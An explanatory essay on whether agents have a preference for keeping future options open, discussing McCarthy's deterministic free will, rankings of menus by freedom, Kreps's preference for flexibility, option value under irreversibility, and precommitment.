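# Whether agents can have preferences for keeping their future options open

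## Free choice and the wish for more choices

An agent with a preference for open options favours, other things equal, the course of action that leaves more to choose from later. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have asked why an agent would have this preference and whether it could ever be more than a means to something else. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gives the example of a commuter who drives to work instead of cycling so that he can shop on the way home if he wants to. He may well drive straight home, but he uses petrol and gives up the exercise to leave the decision until the evening.

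An option is something the agent could do. A menu is the set of options from which it will choose later, so the commuter is choosing in the morning between two menus for the evening. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and it need not be conscious. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, reserves it for states inside an agent that represent how much an outcome or an action is worth. He thinks many animals, including some insects, have such states without deliberating or being able to give reasons. His usage is stricter because a creature could choose consistently without representing the value of anything. The looser usage is more convenient for a question about agents of every kind, because it lets us establish whether an agent favours larger menus before asking what inside it is responsible.

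The commuter wants the car because of what he might do with it, so his preference for the larger menu is derived from what the menu leads to. An intrinsic preference would be a liking for the larger menu apart from anything it leads to, just as some people like having a full bookshelf whether or not they will read the books. The two kinds of preference are hard to tell apart by watching what he does, since either would lead him to choose the car.

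A cost test can show whether a preference for more options is merely derived from the results the agent expects. Suppose the commuter finds driving and cycling equally pleasant, but parking costs three pounds. Every shop on the route will be shut that evening, and he has no other use for the car. Driving then adds only the option of stopping at a shut shop, which cannot improve his expected result. If he pays for parking because he doesn't know the shops are shut, the test shows only that he is badly informed. If he knows and still pays, his preference for the larger menu is not merely derived. The test does not show where that preference came from. He may value choice for its own sake, or he may have a habit that made sense when the shops were open.

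### A deterministic agent that chooses

An agent that can choose freely may not want more choices. McCarthy's theory is a good test of this because he wrote it in formulas, so readers can check whether they include such a preference.

His target is free will in a world where earlier events fix everything that happens, including events in the brain. He claims that a deterministic process can still choose, provided it works in two stages. In the first stage the agent lists the actions open to it and computes what each would bring about. In the second it compares the results and does the action whose result it prefers. The notation is situation calculus, a logical language for actions and their effects whose basic paper is McCarthy and Hayes (1969), *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. The expression Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows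 when the agent does action a in situation s. For two actions the rule of choice is:

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂.

Under a further formula, whatever the actor chooses in this way is what occurs. The first stage uses a branching theory, because Result assigns an outcome to each action without determining which action will happen, which is left to the second stage. The agent therefore considers several possible futures during a computation that can have only one outcome. McCarthy attributes the feeling of freedom to the agent's ability to observe itself after it has listed the alternatives but before it has picked one.

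His smallest example is "greedy John". John can do A₁, which leaves him with two million dollars, or A₂, which leaves him with one million. He prefers situations in which he is richer, so he does A₁. He could have done A₂ in the sense that it was one of his options and had a definite result.

In an earlier paper, *Free Will—Even for Robots* (2000), McCarthy makes this sense of "could" exact with a system of automata, machines whose next state depends only on their present state and the signals they receive. To find out what one automaton can bring about, he cuts its output lines, replaces them with free inputs, and checks which conditions some sequence of inputs would produce. In his example, the first automaton emits the signal 2 at the start, which moves the second automaton from state 0 to state 2. If it had emitted 1, the second would have gone to state 1. The first automaton can therefore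 put the second in state 1 but won't, a case of "I can, but I won't," which McCarthy took from his four-year-old daughter, Sarah.

On this theory, free will depends on how a system works inside. A noughts-and-crosses program that considers its possible moves has free will, but one that plays identically by looking up each position in a table doesn't. McCarthy thought nearly all animal behaviour also lacks it, because a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly reacts without comparing anything. He accepted that experiments could prove him wrong and proposed one for apes. The ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and the prize bounces down through six visible baffles to either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them could manage the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it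 was predicting results rather than recalling a rule.

### When one situation is freer than another

McCarthy takes up the wish for more choices in a later section of the same paper, which he describes as less worked out than the rest. His other examples resemble the car. Learning mathematics widens one's choice of scientific careers, money widens the range of cars one can buy, and a person who escapes from Cuba gains a choice of what to read, what to say and where to travel. To compare such situations he proposes an ordering. One situation is at least as free as another if everything achievable by a single action in the second is achievable in the first. "Everything" ranges over fluents, which are conditions that can hold in one situation and fail in another, such as being at home or having groceries. In symbols, s₁ ≥ᶠ s₂ when, for every fluent f:

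(∃a) Holds(f, Result(Does(person, a), s₂)) → (∃a) Holds(f, Result(Does(person, a), s₁)).

If M(s) is the set of conditions that the person can reach from s in one action, the definition is M(s₂) ⊆ M(s₁). From the freer situation, s₁, the person can reach every condition that they can reach from s₂, and perhaps others.

Suppose the commuter's evening has three possible results: going straight home (h), coming home with groceries (g), and coming home by the river path, which is closed to cars (r). If he walked to work and has time only for the direct route, his menu is {h}. With the car it is {h, g}, and with the bicycle it is {h, r}. Both vehicles leave him freer than walking does, but the ordering does not rank the car against the bicycle, because each menu contains a result that the other lacks. The definition therefore cannot rank the case that was supposed to illustrate having more choices,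 unless one decides that the river path does not matter.

The ordering ranks two menus only when one contains the other, so it leaves most pairs unranked when there are many possible results. Three possible results make seven non-empty menus and 21 pairs of menus. In 12 of these pairs, one menu contains the other. The other nine are unranked: three pairs of single-result menus, three pairs of two-result menus, and three pairs that match a single result with the other two, such as {g} and {h, r}. Ten possible results make 522,753 pairs, of which the ordering ranks only 57,002, about 11 per cent.

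The definition has two further weaknesses, and both affect the examples it was meant to cover. First, if "everything achievable" includes every describable condition, hardly any change makes a person freer. The man who escapes from Cuba can no longer walk down his old street in Havana, which he could have done before with one action, so under the definition his new situation is not at least as free as his old one. Somebody has to choose which conditions count. Second, how free a situation is depends on how far ahead one looks, and the definition allows only a single action. In the automaton paper McCarthy defined what an agent can do by whole sequences of outputs. If the commuter is allowed enough steps, he can cycle home, fetch the car and go to the shops, so having the bicycle only delays his shopping.

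### Ranking menus by counting

One can rank every pair by counting. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), showed which assumptions lead there. They start from a relation "offers at least as much freedom as" between menus, assume that it is transitive and that every menu stands in it to itself, and add three axioms:

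- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two menus with exactly one option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only go home and someone who can only stay in a cell are equal in this respect, since neither has a choice.

- *Strict monotonicity.* A menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.

- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

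A relation that satisfies all three must rank menus only by the number of options in them. For two-option menus, the proof uses four different options a, b, c and d. The menus {a} and {c} rank equally because neither offers a choice. By independence, adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {c, b}. In the same way, {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {d, c}. By transitivity, {a, b} equals {c, d}. All two-option menus therefore rank equally, and the same argument works for larger menus of equal size. Strict monotonicity and independence together rank each size above the one below it. The commuter's car and bicycle therefore rank equally, with two options each.

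The standard objection concerns options that are nearly the same. Under the axioms, a traveller who can take a train or a blue car has as much choice as one who can take a red car or a blue car. The train alone and the red car alone are equal by the first axiom, and adding the blue car to each keeps them equal by independence. Yet most people would say that the first traveller has more choice, because the second traveller's cars differ only in colour. The axioms also imply that a traveller with a red, a blue and a green car would have more choice than either of them.

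Independence is the natural axiom to give up, because how much an option adds depends on which options are already there. One could then count kinds of option, or weight each option by how much it differs from the rest. But any two options differ in countless ways, so these measures need a basis for counting the difference between a train and a car but ignoring the difference between red and blue. The obvious basis is what people want from transport. The ranking of menus then depends on what they lead to, which makes it a poor guide to what an agent with an intrinsic preference for options would prefer. Simply counting options does describe such an agent, though an odd one. It would pay for the green car while knowing that the car could do nothing for it, and so it would show an intrinsic preference on the cost test.

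### Free will as something that evolved

Several writers have linked the ability to choose with survival, and one might expect the wish for open options to follow from this. McCarthy holds that in many environments, animals that compare consequences are more likely to survive than those that do not, and that human free will seems to have evolved for this reason.

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known account of this type in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003). He argues that the free will worth wanting is a set of ordinary competences that require no exemption from the laws of nature. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, summarises Dennett's free will as an evolved capacity that lets humans deal flexibly with complex surroundings. The central notion in *Freedom Evolves* is the "evitable", the opposite of the inevitable. In Dennett's view, freedom grows as organisms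 become able to avoid more of what would otherwise happen to them, especially harmful events.

This comes closer than McCarthy's basic theory to a link with open options, since an organism that can avoid more has more options. But it can have them without any attitude towards them. McCarthy gives the example of a species that evolves a blink reflex, which makes blows to the eye avoidable without any animal making a decision. Dennett agreed, in an email to him, that the reflex involves no significant free will. Deciding whether to push through a thorny bush, by weighing the danger to one's eyes against the advantages, would involve significant free will. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett denied that a free choice needs alternatives at all. Martin Luther, told to renounce his criticism of the Church, is supposed to have answered that he could do no other, and Dennett regards that refusal as free because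 Luther took full responsibility for it. If a person can choose freely with only one option, free choice can hardly require a wish for several.

In *Can evolution explain free will?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) begins with life itself. He describes living things as sets of processes that constrain one another so that the whole persists. Variation arises, and selection favours the arrangements that are good at persisting. Moving and acting on the surroundings help an organism find better conditions, which requires sensors and some internal control. The result is an agent, which acts for reasons over stretches of time rather than only responding to isolated stimuli. Nervous systems add learning and prediction further ahead, and humans can also reason about their own reasons.

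Mitchell disagrees with McCarthy about physics. He rejects strict determinism and thinks that quantum indeterminacy leaves the future "radically open". An open future in this sense is different from having many options. Greedy John has two options in a world where only one future is possible, while a particle whose decay no law fixes in advance has an open future but no options. Mitchell also describes agents as constraining the possibilities around them to bring about what they want. On his view, acting closes off possibilities, so an agent could spend its life successfully narrowing the future.

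### List's three conditions, and AI

If free will is a competence, machines might have it. List offers a checklist, which he takes to be necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- *Intentional agency.* The entity acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has different courses of action open to it.

- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. A committee member's intention to vote yes controls the raising of her arm if she would not have raised it without the intention, and would also have raised it, given the intention, in other similar circumstances.

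To decide whether an AI system meets the conditions, List follows Dennett's method and asks whether our best explanation of its behaviour describes it as making choices. A system can meet the conditions even if its code is deterministic. A description of its beliefs and goals is less detailed than a description of its logic gates, so the same beliefs and goals are compatible with many different gate states, which may lead to different actions. The system can therefore have more than one possible action at the level of agency, even though each gate can do only one thing. McCarthy's theory of branching inside a deterministic agent is very similar, but he places the branches in the agent's own calculation, while List places them in the explanation of the agent.

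McCarthy and List disagree about simple machines. McCarthy grants free will to chess programs because they compare the consequences of moves. List denies it to a chess computer and to a thermostat, since one can explain either just as well without mentioning choice, and by some standards more simply. McCarthy (2006), in *Information in Artificial Intelligence*, had conceded that one can understand a thermostat's behaviour without ascribing any beliefs to it. He still thought it worth crediting with three possible beliefs (too cold, okay, too hot) because a theory should cover its smallest case, just as mathematicians include 1 among the numbers. List's view is stronger where the aim is to explain what a machine does. McCarthy's criterion is more useful to somebody building one, who can inspect the program.

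For more complex systems, List thinks an explanation in terms of choice may be the only practicable one, in which case ascribing free choice to them is justified. He does not require consciousness, which he treats as a separate question. Nor does he think that acting only when prompted rules an AI system out, since its agency may lie dormant between prompts, as a hibernating animal's does. He takes more seriously the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and may lack stable beliefs or desires, but he considers this largely an empirical question. The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela has since applied this kind of checklist to two agents built on large language models and concluded that they meet all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. None of the conditions concerns how many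 options an agent has or whether it would like more, so even if Martela is right, his conclusion doesn't show whether either agent would give up anything for more options.

### Whether choosing brings a wish for more choice

On all these accounts, free will is a capacity to choose among options. A wish for more choice is a preference between menus, and an agent can have the capacity without the preference. McCarthy calls his own theory partial because its basic formulas don't cover whether the actor knows it has choices or prefers situations with more of them.

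Greedy John shows what is missing. Put him in front of two doors. Behind one he will find both of his original actions, A₁ and A₂. Behind the other he will find only A₁. John compares results, foresees two million dollars either way, and is indifferent. Charge him a dollar for the door with the larger menu and he takes the other. In general, an agent that knows what it will want and what every option will bring can value a menu at the value of the best thing on it:

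V(M) = the highest u(x) among the options x in M,

where u(x) is how much the agent values the result of x. A new option never lowers V, and it raises V only if it beats everything already there. What such an agent wants is a better best option. It will not pay for one that it knows it would leave on the shelf, and so on the cost test it shows no intrinsic preference for choice.

Being able to choose neither requires nor rules out wanting more choices. McCarthy leaves open what an actor prefers, so a second John could rank situations by how many actions they offer. This John would pay the dollar and then, faced with both actions, take whichever leads to the situation that offers more actions. Both men list their actions, compare the results and do what they prefer, so they have free will in the same sense and to the same degree.

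The appeal to survival does not show that an agent which compares its options will want more of them either. An animal gains from comparing consequences when its options differ in what they bring. Seeking further options is another habit, with its own drawbacks. McCarthy mentions one of these, which is that comparing consequences is too slow for many situations, and much training aims to replace it with automatic reaction. Even if selection has favoured comparing consequences, it may not have favoured seeking more options. People also do not always want more options. McCarthy points out that they burn their bridges and promise to love until death, and he found the conditions for this too difficult to formalise.

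McCarthy's earlier paper gives a better idea of what has to be added. He describes a typical chess program as trying its legal moves one after another and keeping the one with the highest score. It never considers the set of moves itself. Human players do this when they call a position cramped, meaning that it has few moves that are not disastrous, and they think it worth cramping an opponent even when they see nothing else wrong with the opponent's position. McCarthy suggests that a robot that could consider its own possibilities in this way might conclude that it has too few and see to it that it has more in similar situations later. One of the thoughts he wants a robot to be able to represent is "It is better to have an increased set of choices." He supplies this as knowledge to build in and does not derive it from the mechanism of choice.

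However, an agent that can represent its menu may still see no point in enlarging it. Greedy John has no reason to, because he already knows what he will want and what each action will bring him. The chess player does have a reason, because she cannot calculate to the end of the game and a position with many playable moves is less likely to leave her without a good one. McCarthy's applicant, who can try any university next year and need not decide yet, has a similar reason. The commuter at eight in the morning does not know whether he will feel like cooking or what is left in the refrigerator, so the car may well be worth the parking fee to him.

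## Keeping options because future wants and facts are uncertain

Like the commuter, an agent that cares only about results has a reason to want a larger menu if it will know more by the time it chooses. Suppose two options, a and b, will be available tomorrow. With probability 0.6, a will be worth 10 to the agent and b will be worth nothing. With probability 0.4, the values will be reversed. The agent will find out which is the case before it chooses.

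If the agent can keep only a, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it can keep only b, it expects 4. If it keeps both, it takes whichever turns out to be worth 10, so the menu {a, b} is worth 10. An agent that already has a will therefore pay up to 4 to keep b, although b is the worse option on its own and will probably go unused. This 4 is the option value of keeping b, meaning how much better the agent expects to do by deciding later, with more knowledge, than by deciding now:

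option value = E[the value of the best option] − the highest E[value] of any single option = 10 − 6 = 4,

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability.

If p is the probability that a will be the better option, the option value is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is 5 when the odds are even and 1 when p is 0.9. When p is 1, it is zero, and the agent, like greedy John, will not pay a dollar for the second option.

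An uncertain agent has reason to keep b only if it also learns something that could change its choice. Suppose that it gets only a forecast, which is right with probability 0.8 whichever option is better. By following the forecast it can expect 8, which is 2 more than it can expect from taking a regardless, so b is worth 2. If the forecast is right with probability 0.6, the agent can expect 6 either way, so b is worth nothing even though the agent still learns a little from the forecast. In all these cases the agent values the larger menu only for the improvement in its expected result, so its preference for that menu is derived.

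### Kreps's theorem

The values of a and b might be uncertain because the agent doesn't know the facts or because it doesn't know what it will want. The economist David Kreps studied uncertain wants in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He asked what an observer who sees only how a person ranks menus can infer about that person's view of the future.

Like greedy John, a person who knows exactly what she will want looks only at the best item on a menu. She may prefer a restaurant that serves steak and salad to one that serves only salad, but then the steakhouse must be just as good for her as the restaurant with both. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both to each of the others, no single known taste can account for her ranking. Kreps asked which rankings of this kind one can put down to uncertainty about future tastes. He assumed a finite number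 of items and a complete and consistent ranking of menus, and added two axioms:

- *Preference for flexibility.* A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains. This rules out, for example, a dieter who avoids restaurants with tempting desserts.

- *Useless additions stay useless.* If adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no improvement either. If a diner gains nothing when soup joins steak and salad, she gains nothing when soup joins steak, salad and fish.

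If a ranking satisfies both axioms, there is a set S of possible future tastes, with probabilities p(s), such that the person ranks menus by

V(M) = Σ p(s) × [the highest u(x, s) among the items x in M], summed over the tastes s in S,

where u(x, s) is how much she would value item x if she turned out to have taste s. In words, a menu is worth the expected value, over her possible future tastes, of the best item on it. The calculation for {a, b} above is a case with two tastes.

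However, the axioms concern only how the person ranks menus. The proof constructs the tastes and probabilities as one way to represent that ranking. The theorem therefore shows that she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, but she might rank menus this way for some other reason.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with just such an agent. It ranks menus by counting, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, and its ranking satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. If the items are a red, a blue and a green car, either of the following sets of equally likely tastes reproduces it:

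| Possible taste | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First set, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A menu's value is the sum of the best available numbers in a set's three rows. With the first set, any one car scores 4, any two score 5 and all three score 6. With the second set, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank larger menus higher, but they have no taste in common, since the agent is indifferent between two of the colours in every row of the first set and in no row of the second. Kreps's observer can't distinguish an agent that knows it will drive the red car, and pays for the green one just to have more cars, from one that can't predict its favourite colour.

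An agent can be described in terms of possible tastes under weaker assumptions than Kreps made. *Closure operators* (2022) proves that every ordering of menus has a similar representation, with at most 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) states for n items, or 14 for the three cars. This includes orderings that favour smaller menus, so some states must count against a menu. Being describable in this way is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has any of these tastes in mind.

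### Using lotteries to identify the tastes

Dekel and his co-authors narrowed the possible interpretations by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose the first menu offers the red car or a coin toss between the blue and the green, and the second adds a coin toss between the red and the blue. With the first set of tastes in the table, the extra toss is never better than the best of the other two items, so both menus score 5. With the second set, an agent with taste 2 values the extra toss at 1.5 and each of the other items at 1, so the score rises from 4.5 to 5. An observer who sees whether the agent pays for the extra toss can rule out one of the two sets.

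Dekel and colleagues prove that this works in general. They assume that, under each possible future taste, a lottery is worth the average value of its prizes, as expected-utility theory requires. The set of tastes that fits the agent's ranking is then essentially unique, and a more uncertain agent has a larger set. The main condition on behaviour is that the agent is indifferent to also being allowed to choose at random among the items on a menu. In a corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) gave counterexamples to two of the original theorems and repaired the theorems by strengthening an axiom in each.

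Using lotteries also rules out agents that value a menu simply by counting its options. Dekel and his co-authors require that small changes to a menu make only small differences to its value. An agent that counted options would break this condition because it would treat two nearly identical coin tosses as two options. If their odds gradually converged, the menu's value would drop suddenly when the tosses became identical. A subtler preference for having choices could still satisfy all the conditions.

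Dekel and his co-authors consider agents that know their picture of the future is incomplete. A diner who books a table months ahead may know that something she hasn't thought of could affect what she will want. She cannot list such things, but she may still rank menus as if she had listed every way she might feel about the food. Dekel and his co-authors leave open whether such an agent foresees its possible tastes.

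Even a unique set of tastes does not reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is. In the example with a and b, the agent thinks option a has a 0.6 probability of being the better option, and values the better option at 10. An agent that thinks the two options are equally likely to be better, but would value a at 12 if a were better and b at 8 if b were better, also values the menus {a}, {b} and {a, b} at 6, 4 and 10. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that rankings of menus never separate the probability of a taste from its strength, because raising one can always be offset by lowering the other.

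His remedy is to let the menu depend on something that everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract today and will learn tomorrow whether demand for her goods is high or low. Only she will know the demand, but consumer confidence will be public, so the contract can offer her different choices at high and low confidence. Suppose that the two levels of confidence are equally likely, and that she is just willing to give up a 30-point improvement in her chance of getting a large order when confidence is low for a 10-point improvement when it is high. A large order is useful to her only if demand is high, so she must think high demand three times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar exchange shows that she thinks low demand three times as likely when confidence is low as when it is high, she must put the probability of high demand at 3/4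 when confidence is high and 1/4 when it is low. The method works only if the observable conditions shift her expectations enough. Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, obtain a similar result from choices over many periods, which also reveal how much the agent discounts the future.

### Irreversible decisions and uncertain facts

The same arithmetic holds for an agent that knows what it wants but is unsure of the facts. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed it for decisions that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now or leave it wild. If he leaves it wild, he can decide again in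 a second period, when he will know what each use is worth. If he develops it, it stays developed. Writing B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, the values of the two courses are:

develop now: B₁(developed) + E[B₂(developed)]

leave wild: B₁(wild) + E[the higher of B₂(wild) and B₂(developed)].

An analyst who overlooks the chance to learn will replace the last term with the higher of the two averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, including himself, did this. The correct term is at least as large as that average, because an owner who picks the better use in each case does at least as well on average as one who picks a single use for every case. The difference is the option value, which can be positive even if the owner does not dislike risk.

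Let developed land be option a and wild land option b, with the same probabilities and values as before. Suppose that developing now also brings a profit of 3 in the first period, while wild land brings nothing until the second. If the owner compares only average values, developing is worth 3 + 6 = 9 and waiting is worth 6, so he builds. Once he allows for learning, waiting is worth 10, so he leaves the land wild. If the immediate profit were 5, developing would be worth 11 and he should build at once. The option value is 4, so an immediate profit of more than 4 justifies giving up the option.

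Economists use "option value" for several quantities, which can lead to mistakes. Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Fisher argues that it equals the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define for firms, which is the value of being able to postpone an investment. But the two differ in the example when the immediate profit is 3. An owner who had to settle everything today would build and expect 9. An owner who can postpone expects 10, so being able to postpone is worth 1, while the quasi-option value is 4. Fisher's subtraction works only when the owner would leave the land wild for now under either calculation. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, also treats them as two concepts.

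According to the OECD's account of quasi-option value, waiting is worthwhile only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An owner who will never find out what the wild land is worth has nothing to wait for. The OECD also notes that spending can be as irreversible as environmental damage, for example when a country invests in a fishing fleet that it can't convert to other uses. If a town must build an expensive sea wall to save a marsh, building it keeps the marsh as an option but uses up money that could have gone to something else. The town can't decide whether to build just by aiming to keep its options open, because it will lose some options either way.

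The result is also less general when the owner can develop any fraction of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the prospect of learning makes people more cautious about irreversible steps in more cases than economists had recognised. It also finds that this effect fails for agents that are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Such an agent may not take the more flexible course even when it expects to learn more.

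### The same ranking without ordinary uncertainty

A liking for freedom can look like uncertainty even when it is much more sensible than the car-counting agent's. Nehring (2003), in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, gives two reasons why someone might value a menu differently from its best item. She may be unsure of her future preferences, or she may value freedom of choice for its own sake. His theorem applies to both. The version he published as *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) presents the result in terms of uncertain future preferences.

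In Nehring's method, as Dekel and his co-authors summarise it, each possible taste divides the options into two classes, say satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Each taste has a weight, and a menu gets that weight if at least one of its options is satisfactory for that taste. The classes can also stand for attributes, in which case a menu gets an attribute's weight if at least one of its options has that attribute.

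In the earlier example, a traveller can choose between a train, a red car and a blue car. If going by road has a weight of 6 and going by rail has a weight of 4, the blue car alone is worth 6, the train alone is worth 4, and the two together are worth 10. Adding the red car to the blue one adds no value, so the standard objection to counting options does not apply to these weights.

These are also the numbers from the first example. One traveller might have them because she will need to go by road with probability 0.6 and by rail with probability 0.4, and meeting either need is worth 10 to her. Another might know that she will always drive, but value being able to go by road at 6 and being able to go by rail at 4. The two travellers rank all menus the same way and pay the same for the train. The first traveller's preference for the larger menu is derived and the second's is intrinsic, but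 nobody could tell this from their choices of menus alone.

Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, add a third explanation of the same behaviour. They keep Kreps's first axiom, that a larger menu is never worse, and drop the second. They prove that every ranking of menus that satisfies the first axiom fits an agent that is unsure of its future tastes and extremely pessimistic about them. Without using probabilities, this agent works out the best it could do from the menu under each possible taste and values the menu at the lowest of these figures.

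A pessimist in this example could have one of two tastes. Under the first, a is worth 6 and b is worth 10. Under the second, a is worth 10 and b is worth 4. If the pessimist has only a, it expects the first taste and a value of 6. If it has only b, it expects the second and a value of 4. With both, it can get 10 whichever taste it has, so it too values adding b to a at 4.

Dropping Kreps's second axiom allows some odd rankings. Suppose a shopper sees no advantage in two options over one, but likes to have three. Adding a blue car to a red one is useless to him, but adding it to a red and a green one is not, which violates the axiom. Gorno and Natenzon's theorem still covers him. He behaves as if he feared that any two cars might both turn out to be worthless to him, so that only a third would make him safe. Any agent that never minds extra options, even one that values options only for themselves,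 behaves like some pessimist. So we have no reason to believe an explanation based on uncertainty just because it fits an agent's choices of menus.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines an agent's ranking of menus with its later choices from them. The ranking shows which tastes the agent expects to have, and the frequencies of its repeated choices show which tastes it does have. If a diner pays extra for a restaurant with salad on the menu and then orders steak every time, she was wrong about wanting salad, or she wanted it on the menu for some other reason.

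Ahn and Sarver need two conditions for the expected and actual tastes to agree. First, if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option. In their words, "availability per se is not desirable." The traveller who pays for the train and always drives violates this condition. Second, if the agent sometimes chooses the added option, adding it must have made the menu better. Ties are an exception, since an agent may toss a coin between two identical cups and lose nothing when one of them breaks. To exclude ties, Ahn and Sarver apply the second condition only when the agent would still sometimes choose the option after any slight change to it and to the rest of the menu. If both conditions hold, a single set of tastes explains both stages, and choices of menus and choices from them together determine the probability and strength of each taste, which choices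 of menus alone cannot do.

An agent's later choices from a menu can also distinguish between explanations based on uncertainty. In a model by Haluk Ergin, an agent can work out its own tastes only with effort. Gorno and Natenzon show that this agent chooses from a menu differently from their pessimist.

An agent can satisfy Ahn and Sarver's first condition and still partly value options for their own sake. Suppose the agent in the first example pays 5 to keep b, when b should be worth only 4, and later chooses b 40 per cent of the time. It meets the condition because it does use b. From its two sets of choices, an observer would conclude that having b instead of a is worth 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 to the agent whenever it wants b. The observer can check this by waiting until the agent wants b and asking what it would then pay to swap a for b. If it would pay only 10, then b was worth 4 in advance.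 The other 1 might reflect an intrinsic preference for options, but it might also reflect an exaggerated idea of how often b would be useful, or a dislike of risk.

A more direct method is to change what the agent knows before it picks a menu. Suppose the better of two options, a and b, is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the probability that a is better rises from 0.6 to 0.9. An agent that averages over its possible futures will now pay 1 to keep b, down from 4. A traveller who values being able to go by rail for its own sake has no reason to change her price. Neither does a pessimist, who judges each menu by its worst case. It values a alone at 0 and the pair at 10, so it will pay 10 to keep b at any probability short of certainty. An observer who looked only at whether the price fell could therefore mistake the pessimist for someone who values choice for its own sake.

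The cost test avoids this problem, because even a pessimist has no use for b once it knows that a will be better. But the agent must be completely certain. If a 1 per cent doubt remains, b is worth 0.1 to the agent that averages and still worth 10 to the pessimist. Removing all doubt is much easier for facts than for wants. For example, we can open both doors and show greedy John the money, but we can't prove to a diner in January that she will want steak in March.

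## Why an agent may want fewer options

The diner may also be sure in January that she will want steak in March, and wish that she wouldn't. She then has a reason to book a table somewhere that doesn't serve it. This would be a commitment, the deliberate removal of one of her own later options. McCarthy suggested that people make commitments because they fear their preferences will change, or because the commitment benefits them now. An agent that commits breaks Kreps's first axiom, that a larger menu is never worse. If it can have good reasons for doing so, rationality does not require a preference for open options.

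### Expected changes of preference

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths, and still get home. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz (1955) used these orders as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, where he asked why an agent that correctly foresees its circumstances and desires might still abandon its own plans.

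His answer concerns how agents discount the future. Suppose an agent values a plan by adding up the satisfaction it will bring at each date, weighted by how far off that date is. Today has a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4. On Monday the agent compares a reward of 6 on Tuesday with a reward of 10 on Wednesday. The first is worth 6 × 0.5 = 3 and the second 10 × 0.4 = 4, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday the early reward is worth 6 and the later one 10 × 0.5 = 5, so it takes the 6, even though it has learned nothing new.

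Strotz proved that an agent of this kind is sure to keep to its plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion in every period, so that λ(t) = kᵗ, where λ(t) is the weight of a date t periods away and k is a constant. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the agent would prefer to wait on both days. With the original weights, it would give up as much as 1 on Monday to have the early reward withdrawn.

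People do pay to limit their own options. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites the economist Alfred Marshall's earlier observation that poor people bought coal or alcohol in small amounts at retail prices when they could have kept a cheaper stock at home. Strotz called limiting one's future choices "precommitment" and saw nothing irrational in it. When precommitment is impossible, he recommended "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. For example, if Ulysses had no rope to tie him to the mast, he would have to sail around the Sirens' island.

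### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent can take a reward of 6 at once or wait for 10. On Monday, it can give up 0.5 to have the 6 withdrawn. Philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a decision tree like this. A naive chooser picks the best path and assumes it will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

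| Chooser | On Monday | On Tuesday | Result, as valued on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps both options and expects to wait | Takes the 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 0.5 to remove the early reward | Has to wait | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Resolute | Keeps both options and plans to wait | Waits | 4 |

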